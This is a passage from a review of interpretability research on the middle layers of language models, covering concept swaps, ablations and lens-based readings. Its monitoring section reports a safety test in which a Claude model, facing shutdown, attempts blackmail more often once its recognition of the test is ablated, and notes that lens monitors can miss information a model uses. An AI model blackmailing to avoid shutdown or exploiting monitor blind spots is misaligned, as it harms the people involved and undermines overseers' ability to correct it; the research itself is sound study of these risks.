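The two middle terms are the information that only one source provides. XOR has 1 bit of synergy and two copies have 1 bit of redundancy, with the other parts zero in each case. Ordinary information theory gives only three equations for these four unknowns, so a further definition is needed. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) defines redundancy as the smaller of the two sources' contributions for each value of the target, averaged over those values.

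They apply an extension called integrated information decomposition, in which the target is the state of the same two sources one step later. While a model generates 100 tokens, they record the length of each attention head's output vector at every token. For every pair of heads, they then measure how much synergy and how much redundancy persist from one token to the next. Each head gets a synergy score and a redundancy score, averaged over all pairs that include it. They rank the heads on each score, subtract one rank from the other, and average the differences within each layer.

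In Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, the middle layers ranked as most synergistic and the early and late layers as most redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern when its experts, the alternative MLP blocks to which tokens are routed, were used for the analysis. The researchers call the middle layers a "synergistic core" but give no percentage boundaries. Pythia-1B lacked the pattern at the start of training and developed it gradually, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

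Damaging the core had larger effects than damaging other parts. Removing heads in order of synergy changed the models' output probabilities more than removing them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads or to the most redundant ones. When Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only half the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training the synergistic half improved the model most, but with supervised training the choice of heads made no such difference.

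*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the core as "causally necessary". The experiments show that these heads matter, but not that synergy is the reason. Heads in the middle layers could matter more for some other reason, and a random selection includes heads from every depth. Comparing synergistic and redundant heads from the same layer would be a better test.

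The measure is also only indirect evidence of pooling. The length of a head's output shows how much the head added to the residual stream, but not what it added. Two heads could count as synergistic because the lengths of their outputs together predict those lengths at the next token, even if no later component combines the outputs. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification and that their analysis of heads leaves out MLP blocks, which do much of the combining. Working with pairs also misses synergy that appears only among three or more heads, just as no two of three random bits reveal whether the sum of all three is odd or even.

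Attention sinks could affect this measure too. Heads that attend mostly to the first token are common in the middle layers. They produce very little output, so their recorded lengths may mainly reflect when they switch on. Repeating the analysis with the sinks removed would show how much of the pattern depends on them.

### Where small changes leave the output unchanged

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, study stability by moving gradually from one activation to another. They take two prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "in". If $A$ and $B$ are the activations at the last token after the first layer, they replace $A$ with a mixture and measure how far the final activation moves:

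$$d(\alpha) = \big\lVert F(A) - F\big(A + \alpha(B - A)\big)\big\rVert$$

Here $F$ is all the remaining layers, running on the first prompt. If $F$ were linear, $d$ would rise in a straight line as $\alpha$ went from 0 to 1. For dissimilar prompts, the curve was flat near both ends and jumped sharply in between. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the curve was close to a straight line, which they take to mean that both activations lie in the same region.

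They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. Untrained models gave nearly straight lines, so the boundaries seem to reflect distinctions the models have learned.

This work is sometimes relevant to the middle band but doesn't locate it. The intervention comes after the first layer and the measurement after the last, so the jump could arise anywhere in between. The blended-country test avoids this problem by recording activations at every layer. In one check, Janiak and colleagues made the replacement after layer 7 of 28 (L25) in Qwen2-1.5B. The curves were smoother but still had a clear jump, so at least some of the sharpening happens after that layer. Making the replacement at every layer in turn would show where the jump fades.

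### Removing, swapping and repeating layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested how much each layer matters in GPT-2 and Pythia models by deleting it or swapping it with its neighbour. They deleted a layer by setting everything it would add to the residual stream to zero, and ran the tests on a million tokens of text.

Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. The middle layers were far more robust, and swapping two of them did less damage than deleting one. Overall, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* had already reported that deleting any single layer other than the first barely affected prediction.

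Lad and colleagues propose four stages. The model first joins neighbouring tokens into words and names, then builds more abstract features. From about halfway through, it converts these features into predictions, which the last layer or layers sharpen. They warn that the boundaries are fuzzy and that stages can overlap. Their evidence for the halfway change also depends on the vocabulary, because it relies on the logit lens and on neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens.

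The middle layers' robustness to deletion seems to conflict with the idea that they do the most important integration. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that studies which found these layers dispensable used tasks that require little integration. The size of the intervention could also matter, because deleting one layer leaves its neighbours intact, whereas damaging a quarter of all heads may leave no substitute. An average over ordinary text can also hide the fact that a layer is essential for a few facts. In the invented Norway example, deleting layer 40 would prevent the model from retrieving "krone" but hardly affect its accuracy over a million tokens.

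*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports that replacing the middle layers of Llama2-7B with copies of the centre layer hurts performance much more than skipping them. The paper's explanation is that skipping layers keeps activations in a representation space that the layers share, while applying the same layer repeatedly pushes them out of it. A shared space would make broadcast easier, but layers can share a format without using the same content. A model may also tolerate the loss of a layer because that layer was adding very little.

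### Comparing the ranges

The table gives depths as percentages where the studies report boundaries or layer numbers that can be converted. It includes the J-lens estimate for comparison.

| Method | Models | Depth range | What the range signifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens readings and vectors | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About L38–92 | Readings show concepts more than next words |
| Matrix-based entropy | Pythia | Middle layers, no boundaries given | A prompt's activations lie mostly along a few directions |
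| First-token length and attention sinks | Several families, 410M to 120B parameters | About L20–85 | One activation dominates and many heads fetch little |
| Linear classifiers on activations | Several families | Best at L25–75 | Information useful for classification is easiest to read |
| Intrinsic dimension | Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo, Pythia | About L19–63 | Activations of different texts vary in the most ways |
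| Intrinsic dimension | OPT | About L53–72 | The same, but later |
| Synergy between heads or experts | Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V2 Lite | Middle layers, no boundaries given | Pairs jointly predict their own later activity |
| Interpolated activations | OLMo, Qwen2 | None located | Outputs change abruptly between learned distinctions |
| Deleting or swapping layers | GPT-2, Pythia | Most layers between the first and last | No single layer is essential for most predictions |

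All the numerical ranges except OPT's include L38–63. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the ranges are wide. The J-lens band covers 54% of the depth and the compression phase 65%, so they would overlap by at least 19 percentage points wherever they were. The first and last layers also have special roles in any transformer, with or without a workspace, so many measures will give different values in the middle than at the ends.

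The boundaries agree less well. Compression and high intrinsic dimension usually begin well before L38, and the high-dimensional phase ends about 30 points before the J-lens band does. Part of the disagreement may come from comparing different models, but even within Llama 3 8B, the large first activation appears at the first layer, while intrinsic dimension rises around layer 6 or 7.

These two measures also respond differently to meaningless text. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words, the peak in intrinsic dimension disappeared. When Skean and colleagues gave Pythia 410M random tokens, entropy rose, mainly in the first few layers. This difference is hard to explain if both measures detect the same structure.

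A stronger test would be whether the ranges move together from model to model. OPT is a good candidate because its high-dimensional phase starts late. If a J-lens fitted to OPT also became readable only after L50, that would be better evidence of a common cause than any overlap in the table. If it became readable at L38, as in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the two methods would probably be detecting different changes.

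## Does the model use what these layers hold?

Most of the measures compared so far describe activations, so they can't show whether the model uses a particular concept at a particular depth. To test that, researchers change the concept there and check whether the output changes to match the new one.

Gurnee and colleagues first asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The model answered "Soccer", but when they swapped "soccer" for "rugby" in its activations, it answered "Rugby". This result is close to what the lens is built to find, since a J-lens vector is a direction that makes the model more likely to say a certain word. A harder test is to change a concept the model never says and predict which other word it should say as a result.

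### Exchanging one concept for another

The main tool for this test is the swap. Let $v_s$ and $v_t$ be the J-lens vectors for "spider" (the source) and "ant" (the target) at one layer, and let $V$ be the matrix with these two vectors as its columns. The swap replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{\dagger}h$$

It works in three steps:

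1. Multiply $h$ by $V^{\dagger}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$. This gives two coordinates, which are the amounts of "spider" and "ant" that together come closest to $h$. Suppose they are (0.9, 0.1).
2. Exchange the coordinates, which is what $\sigma$ does. They become (0.1, 0.9).
3. Multiply the difference, (−0.8, 0.8), by $V$ and add the result to $h$.

Whatever part of $h$ is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

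The pseudoinverse is needed because J-lens vectors overlap. Suppose the vectors for "spider" and "ant" each have length 1 and their inner product is 0.5. An activation containing 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant" then has inner products of 0.95 and 0.55 with them. The second number overstates "ant" because 0.45 of it comes from the overlap with "spider". The pseudoinverse recovers the original 0.9 and 0.1.

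Multiplying out the formula shows that the swap always adds

$$(c_s - c_t)\,(v_t - v_s)$$

The size of the edit therefore depends on how much more strongly the activation represents the source than the target. If the activation represents neither, the swap does almost nothing. A second swap at the next layer would tend to reverse the first. Gurnee and colleagues describe their swaps over several layers as clamped, which presumably means the coordinates stay exchanged throughout.

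For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant" at every token position. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. Neither "ant" nor 6 appears in the prompt, so later layers must have retrieved the leg count of the new animal. If the model had gone straight from "legs" and "webs" to 8, we would not expect this edit to produce 6.

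Swaps also worked on other kinds of intermediate concept:

- **A planned rhyme.** After "The soldier marched into the night," the model ended the next line with "coming fight". The lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line, and swapping it for "light" at every token position changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the plan was already affecting earlier words.
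- **An English word behind a Chinese answer.** Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model gave the Chinese word for "big". Swapping the English tokens "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".
- **A decision.** The model had to repeat its last choice, A, if the outcome had made it happy, or switch to B if it had made it sad. Exchanging the "repeat" and "switch" vectors reversed its choice in both cases.

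### Fifty two-hop questions

Gurnee and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method. For a broader test, they used 50 two-hop prompts, in which the model must identify something and then recall a fact about it. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate, and counted a swap as successful only if the replacement's answer became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

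Gurnee and colleagues swapped intermediates, such as "spider" for "ant", in some runs and answers, such as "8" for "6", in others, at different ranges of layers. Among successful swaps in Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, or roughly 16 layers in a model with 96. This makes it much less plausible, for those cases, that the "spider" vector contained a little of "8" and the "ant" vector a little of "6", so that the swap changed the answer directly without the model using either animal. A hidden answer should take effect at the same depth as an explicit one.

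The failed swaps are harder to interpret. The model might have reached some answers without the intermediate, or used a copy that the swap missed. Its representation of the concept might also not align with any single token's vector. Other experiments swapped one argument across many questions, and their failures were concentrated where the source concept was already weak, as the formula would predict.

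Results in other models vary widely. The same kind of test succeeded on 52%, 29% and 6% of trials in the three models in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. *MicroLens* (2026), which traces and edits activations with both the J-lens and the logit lens, reports success on 73% and 45% of pairs in two fact-lookup tasks. With antonyms, only one swap in 100 worked.

*MicroLens* offers a partial explanation. The swap behaved less like pasting in the new word's activation when the J-lens showed the old word less clearly at that word's own token (a rank correlation of −0.62 over 100 pairs). The paper therefore suggests checking that the lens shows a word at its own token before using that word's vector for a swap.

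*MicroLens* also found that the logit lens worked much better than the J-lens for pushing the model towards saying a particular word by editing the last token's activation. At the layers where logit-lens vectors worked best, they succeeded on every item, while J-lens vectors succeeded on 0% to 7%. The paper explains that at the last token there is no further reasoning for the edit to influence. The J-lens's advantage in Gurnee and colleagues' experiments may therefore be specific to intermediate concepts.

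### Three results in order

The arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" has two intermediate results, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. In Opus 4.5, all three numbers were missing from J-lens readings in the first third of the layers, then rose together until about L71, where 21 reached the top of the list. The number 42 reached the top at about L79, and 49 only in the final layers.

A reading alone could be a scoreboard, so Gurnee and colleagues checked the order with activation patching. Suppose they want the model to proceed as if the first sum were 25:

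1. Average the activations at one layer over many prompts in which the sum is 25.
2. Subtract the average over prompts in which it is 21.
3. Add the difference to the activation at that layer in the original prompt.
4. Measure how far the output moves from 49 towards 57, which is 25 × 2 + 7.

They repeated this at every sampled layer with many replacement values. Changing the first sum altered the answer only at around L71. Changing the product altered it at around L79, and changing the final value altered it only in the last few layers.

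This is good evidence for the order because the patches come from averaged activations and don't use the lens. Patches at earlier layers probably failed because the sum had not yet formed, and those at later layers probably failed because the model had already used it. Similarly, "Norway" in the invented currency example affects the answer only until another layer has retrieved the currency. But the result covers one type of calculation, and L71 and L79 are only two steps apart in the sampled layers.

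Swaps in Sonnet 4.5 show that later layers calculate with these numbers instead of simply passing them to the output:

| Swap | Answer it implies | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 21 → 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 = 133 | 133 became the top prediction |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 = 70 | 70 became the top prediction |
| 4 or 17 → another number | Depends on the number | Essentially none |
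| 7 → another number | Depends on the number | Became more likely, but 49 stayed on top |

Inserting 63 gives two different answers because the remaining operations are different. The fourth row suggests that the model performs the first addition outside the J-space, although it represents the result inside the J-space.

### A Spanish passage labelled as French

Other tasks continue normally when the J-space representation changes. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish, followed by a question or instruction, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. The table shows the results for one passage.

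| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

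Across eight passages, the swap changed the reported language and the answers that depended on it in nearly every trial. It had little effect on how the model continued the text or detected the foreign sentence. "Spanish" appeared in J-lens readings about equally often in all these tasks, but there is evidence that the model used the concept only when it reported the language or gave answers that depended on it.

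Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the other tasks are automatic and bypass the J-space. A simpler explanation for the continuation may be that the swap applied only to the question, so attention heads could still fetch information from the Spanish words in the passage. Those words were equally available when the model named the language, but that answer did change, so the tasks must rely on different information. The difference could be in the information's position or its format. Swapping the language throughout the passage would help to separate these two explanations.

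A second experiment did intervene at every position. The model read text with lines of a fixed width and had to keep track of the number of characters to continue it correctly. It broke its own lines at about the right place, although number tokens almost never appeared in J-lens readings. A swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks.

When the model was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared in the readings, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it had to give the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from F to S. The results were similar across 11 passages.

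The failed swap in the line-break task adds little by itself, because the formula makes the edit close to zero if the count has no sizable J-lens coordinates to exchange. The more important result is that the model kept an accurate count that the lens didn't show, and the count became visible when the question required it.

### Removing the strongest concepts

The experiments above change one chosen concept. To see which abilities depend on the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token position across a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the model's next word. The light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different layers.

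Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but it changed next-word predictions on ordinary text much less. Where those predictions did change, the model usually remained fluent but lost track of something it had inferred from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist behind a species name.

A set of 14 tests on Sonnet 4.5 gave the following results:

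| Effect of ablation | Tests |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even when heavy | MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge), odd-one-out, SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage), sentiment classification, CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable) |
| Scores fall well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5 | Caesar-cipher decoding, analogies, summarisation, TriviaQA (trivia without answer options), two-hop questions, translation, sonnet writing |
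| Depends on whether the model writes out its steps | GSM8K (school mathematics problems), once with written reasoning and once with a direct answer |

The same GSM8K problems were much less affected when the model wrote out its reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down an intermediate result replaces storing it in the J-space. Once the model has written "42", it can read the number back from the text. The arithmetic swaps support this explanation by showing that intermediate results affect direct answers.

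Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel with people, who can do many routine tasks without conscious access but need it for deliberate reasoning. The results of the 14 tests do not fully fit this division. Anthropic's plain-language summary lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that survive without the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues call one-step recall automatic. Yet TriviaQA, which is largely factual recall, is among the tests on which performance collapses without the J-space.

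The answer format may explain the results better. In all five tests where performance survives, the model can choose from a small set of answers or copy one from the text. In all seven where performance collapses, it must produce words that the prompt doesn't supply in the right form. MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, but only MMLU lists the possible answers. J-lens vectors represent words the model is disposed to say, so removing them could make an answer harder to produce while leaving the reasoning behind it intact. Sparing the ten most likely next words protects the next token but not the rest of a sonnet. Asking the same trivia questions with and without answer options would test this explanation.

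The claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space also risks being circular. Gurnee and colleagues say that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need it, which would make the claim true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't yet predict which computations will need the J-space. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* credits the workspace hypothesis with useful predictions but warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations made after the results are known.

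Ablation could also cause damage just by changing the activations a lot. Gurnee and colleagues included a control that removed random directions, and used stricter controls when testing how the model describes experience. In that test, removing ten J-lens vectors in L38–54 made the model's accounts of its own processing more mechanical and detached. Changes of equal size in other directions had little effect, so the size of the change can't explain the result. The same ablation flattened descriptions of other people's experiences, such as someone opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. It therefore seems to affect how the model writes about experience in general, and gives no special evidence that the model has any. Even with controls of equal size, the effect of removing a direction can depend on the layer's coordinates, a problem that arises in work on other models.

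### Can an edit show where information is?

Researchers have disagreed before about what interventions reveal. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. Meng and colleagues gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's embeddings, which made the model much less likely to answer "Seattle". They then restored activations from the normal run, one location at a time, and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Restoring middle-layer MLP activations at the subject's last token had a large effect. They concluded that these MLP blocks store factual associations, and edited the blocks' weights to change individual facts.

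*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that causal tracing, which is meant to show where a fact is stored, gave no insight into which MLP layer was best to edit when replacing a fact. Edits could succeed in layers other than those where tracing had placed the fact. When the paper tested other kinds of edit, such as erasing or amplifying a fact, tracing results were related to success for one kind, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

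Both studies' measurements can be right. Causal tracing identifies activations that carry a fact towards the answer in a particular run. An edit to the weights that replaces the fact only needs to act somewhere that can influence the answer, which might be before or after the place where the model normally retrieves the fact.

Studies of two-hop questions were more like the swap experiments, because they intervened on activations instead of weights. Li et al. changed activations along the logit-lens directions for the intermediate concept. Biran et al. copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, and this sometimes corrected a wrong answer. The corrections suggest that in those cases the model had identified the intermediate concept too late for the layers that should have used it to retrieve the second fact.

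Swaps avoid Hase and colleagues' criticism in one respect. The spider experiment changes what the model represents during a single run and makes no claim about which weights store the number of a spider's legs. The arithmetic result goes further, because patching each number worked in the same layers where the lens showed it. Hase and colleagues failed to find such a match between locating and editing, although the arithmetic edits changed activations and covered only one type of calculation. In the *MicroLens* correlation, a reading also helps to predict whether an edit will work, but the correlation concerns which words can be swapped, not which layer to use.

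A later paper, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), asks the reverse question of whether a successful edit shows where a model keeps information. This question also applies to swaps. A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the change, but the model might also keep the same information elsewhere, or normally use a different direction that the edit happens to influence. Most of Gurnee and colleagues' swaps also cover every token position and a wide range of layers, so a 70% success rate is weak evidence of the exact depth at which the model uses the intermediate.

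The swaps are therefore strong evidence that the model can reason from the concepts in its middle layers, and often does. The arithmetic patches are better evidence about where it does so, because each was applied at a single layer. Repeating these patches on all 50 two-hop prompts would show whether the match between reading and patching holds more widely.

### When the lens shows nothing

These results also matter for anyone using a lens to monitor a model. The readings sometimes reveal something that affects the model's behaviour. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 receives information that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Early in the prompt, the J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model identified the scenario as artificial.

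After Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for these and similar words, the share of responses that explicitly described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The model still refused in most cases, often on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was only one reason for its good behaviour. But a monitor that detected those words would have provided information relevant to what the model did next.

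An empty lens reading doesn't show that the model isn't using the information. In the line-break experiment, a model kept an accurate count and acted on it without any number appearing in the lens. Likewise, a model continuing a past-tense story got the tense right while "past" was missing from the readings. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

An automated audit shows how an empty reading can mislead an investigator. In one transcript, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and Opus 4.6 replied in Russian. Gurnee and colleagues asked an AI agent with J-lens readings whether the model had represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The agent found no specifically Russian words at those positions and answered no. A natural-language autoencoder, a tool trained to describe activations in sentences, had indicated that it had.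 That tool may be wrong, and the agent saw readings from only one layer, but the agent still treated missing words as evidence that the representation was missing.

The way the J-lens averages makes some omissions likely. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, analyse what happens to a direction $v$ of length 1 when the lens matrix $J$ acts on it:

$$\lVert J v\rVert = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

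Here $a$ is the average size of the effect that a small step along $v$ has on the output. The factors $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ lie between 0 and 1, and measure how much of that effect remains after averaging over later token positions and over different texts. If the effect reverses from each position to the next, $\rho_\tau$ is close to 0. If the effect always has size 1 but points in an unrelated direction in each of 1,000 texts, the average over texts has size about 0.03. In that case, $v$ could strongly affect the output in every text and still contribute almost nothing to a reading.

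This could help explain the missing character count, which changes with every token and which the model uses differently as it nears the end of a line. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that preserve effects that alternate across positions. They demonstrate the lenses on a toy task, so we don't yet know whether they would reveal more in a large model.

A reading can also contain sensible words that have nothing to do with the model's decision. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) studied a task in which Llama-3.1-8B accepts or rejects something, and split the activation at the relevant position into its J-space component and the remainder. Swapping only the J-space component left the acceptance rate unchanged at about 46%, while swapping only the remainder reduced it to zero, as did swapping the whole activation. This held whether the J-space component used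 5 vectors or 200. The readings at that position contained words such as "but", "incorrectly" and "instead", which could easily be mistaken for the reason for the decision.

Gurnee and colleagues found nearly the opposite on two-hop prompts. When they made swaps along probe directions, the J-space component produced most of the effect. The difference could come from the task or the model, so a monitor that works in one setting needs to be tested again in another. Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to detect misaligned behaviour. They warn that training could reinforce a harmful behaviour until it becomes automatic. The model might then carry it out without any sign of it in the lens.

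## How does information enter these layers and spread from them?

Swaps and ablations show that later computations depend on concepts in the middle band, but not how those concepts got there or how many components receive them. The model has to pool information across tokens before a concept like "spider" can form, because the concept draws on several words of the prompt.

### Cutting the connections between tokens

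Attention knockout tests when information moves from one position to another by blocking the route. A head turns a set of scores $s_{ij}$ into attention shares with a softmax, so setting a score to minus infinity reduces that share to zero:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = -\infty \;\Rightarrow\; A_{ij} = 0$$

Researchers block the route for every head in a window of neighbouring layers, because information stopped at one layer could otherwise cross at the next. They then move the window up through the model and measure how much the probability of the correct answer falls at each depth.

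*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) applied this method to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Blocking the last token's access to the relation ("is owned by") did the most damage in earlier layers, while blocking its access to the subject ("Beats Music") did the most damage in later ones. By those later layers, early MLP blocks had already added many of the subject's attributes to the activation at the subject's final token. Attention heads then extracted the attribute that the relation called for. The model therefore pools information twice, first within the subject's name and later at the end of the prompt.

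If an attention knockout doesn't worsen the model's output, the result is hard to interpret, because the information may have reached the last token through a third position. The knockout also increases the remaining attention weights, since they must still sum to one, so the head takes more information from other tokens than it normally would.

Punctuation can serve as such a third position. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges and colleagues found that models represent the sentiment of a text at commas and names as well as at emotional words. Removing the sentiment direction reduced accuracy at classifying film reviews, and removing it only at commas caused nearly half of that loss. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the models must have collected that information from earlier words.

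These models are small and old, but some 2026 readings from Claude fit the same pattern. In the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues found "evidence", "confirmed" and "leaked" in the J-lens reading at the tag that closes the incriminating email. The oracle lens's comments on the situation also tend to appear at such boundaries. That lens's training doesn't treat punctuation differently, so the difference presumably comes from the activations. However, these are selected examples, and they don't show that later tokens get the summary from the boundary through attention. Blocking attention to those positions would test that.

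The J-lens can sometimes show what a single head contributes to pooling. Gurnee and colleagues describe a head that attends from British spellings such as "colour" and "labour" back to words such as "Australian" and "Canadian". They combined each of the head's weight matrices with the lens to see which words the head responds to. The query matrix, which helps determine which positions the head attends from, favoured British spellings, while the value and output matrices favoured words for Commonwealth countries. The head therefore seems to bring information about nationality to the position of a British spelling. Gurnee and colleagues speculate that this helps the model work out where each speaker comes from.

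### What gets into the J-space

Information can reach a position without entering the J-space there. To see how information enters the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues built an attribution graph for the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". Its nodes are J-lens vectors and the part of each activation that those vectors don't cover. Each edge is an estimate of how much one node contributes to another.

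In Sonnet 4.5, the node for 42 receives input from nodes for 21 and "doubled". The model seems to have merged the multiplication sign and the number 2 into one operation before applying it. Multiplication has its own node, but 2 contributes only through the remainder at its position. The node for 21 receives some input from "seventeen" and from the remainder at "17", but none from a node for 4. This fits the earlier finding that swapping 4 or 17 had essentially no effect.

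The graph covers only part of the computation, because most of the influence on the output flows through remainders. Gurnee and colleagues also selected the part they show. Still, the graph suggests that the J-space often holds results, while much of the computation that produces them happens elsewhere.

Which results appear in these layers depends partly on the task and on whether the prompt mentions the concept. For example, a question about line length brought a character count into the readings. In the experiments where the model copied an unrelated sentence, naming a concept in the prompt put it in the readings on most trials, and telling the model to concentrate on it increased that rate only modestly. Telling the model not to think about the concept left it there about as often as just mentioning it did. Telling the model that the concept was irrelevant to the task kept it out much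 more often, though not always.

Training also changes what can be read from these layers. Gurnee and colleagues gave a message about taking Tylenol to a model before and after it was trained to be an assistant. At the word "is" in "all my pain is gone", the assistant model's readings included "unsafe" and "dangerous" if the dose was 8,000 mg, and "safe" if it was 1,000 mg. The earlier model's readings were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Both models received the same text, so training must have changed what the model computed at that position or what it put into the J-space. Similar patterns appeared with bereavement, other dangers and answers that the model had to withhold, although each set had only seven to ten prompts.

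Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't found what causes a representation to enter the J-space, but they suspect that something like human attention selects it.

They measured how much a direction's strength after passing through a weight matrix varied from head to head, compared with random directions. High variation means that particular heads specialise in that direction. J-space directions scored far above random for the value and output matrices, which determine what information heads move, but only somewhat above it for the query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend. The signals that route information may therefore lie largely outside the J-space. If so, J-lens readings would often show what a head moved but not why.

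### One swap, several questions

If the broadcast claim is right, many different computations can use a concept once it is in the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this by making the same swap in prompts that call for different facts about the same subject, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". Swapping "France" for "China" across a band of intermediate layers changed the answers to China's capital, language and continent.

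The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four subjects, with 12 ways to replace one subject with another, which made 192 trials in total. The expected answer became the model's top prediction in 76 trials (40%). Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 (53%).

The averages combine categories with very different success rates. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, some of the trials with months, few with animals, and none of the 48 with number words. When a swap failed, the model usually gave the correct answer for the original subject, but the expected new answer often appeared further down its list of predictions. The edit probably moved the model toward the new answer, but not enough to make it the top prediction.

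Gurnee and colleagues found that the success of a swap depended on how strongly the original concept was present beforehand. They measured this as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens vector, averaged over the subject's position and the position where they read the answer. Countries had the highest similarity and number words the lowest.

The swap formula would produce part of this relationship in any model, because it makes a small edit when the original concept is weak. A failed swap therefore doesn't show that the model lacks a shared representation of the concept. Number words might have a representation that doesn't align with their J-lens vectors, or the model might compute with small integers outside the J-space. The second explanation would fit the arithmetic prompt, where the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

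The country results are good evidence that several computations can read the same vector, but weaker evidence of full broadcast. Each prompt asks only one question, so the test doesn't show several computations receiving "China" during the same run. The prompt also names France, so the swap resembles replacing the word itself, which would change every answer. The result is still informative because the edit changes only two directions, and does so after the model has processed the word for many layers. Using the same swap on countries that the model has to infer would be a harder test.

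### How strongly MLP blocks respond

Behavioural tests can cover only the questions that researchers think to ask. The model's weights offer a more general test, since a broadcast representation should get a stronger response from later components than an ordinary one does. Gurnee and colleagues measure this with MLP gain. They take a direction $v$ of length 1 at layer $\ell$, feed it to the next layer's MLP block by itself, and compare the length of the output with the typical result for random directions $u$:

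$$g(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(v)\rVert}{\text{median}_u\,\lVert \text{MLP}_{\ell+1}(u)\rVert}$$

A gain of 1 means that the block responds to $v$ no more strongly than to a random direction. For J-lens vectors, the median gain was about 1 before the middle band, rose to about 10 within it, and fell again in the last layers. The output directions of individual MLP neurons in the preceding layer had a gain of about 1 at every depth, so the block doesn't respond strongly to a direction just because the model writes to it.

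Gurnee and colleagues repeated the measurement with features from a sparse dictionary, grouped by how closely each feature aligns with the J-space. The most closely aligned 1% had the highest gain, while the least aligned half stayed near 1. In the early part of the band, the top 1% had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. They take this as a sign that the J-lens only partly captures the model's shared representations, since each of its vectors has to match a single token.

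Gain is only an approximation, because an MLP block never receives one direction by itself in normal use. Its response to a concept can depend on everything else in the activation. Suppose a neuron detects spiders by computing

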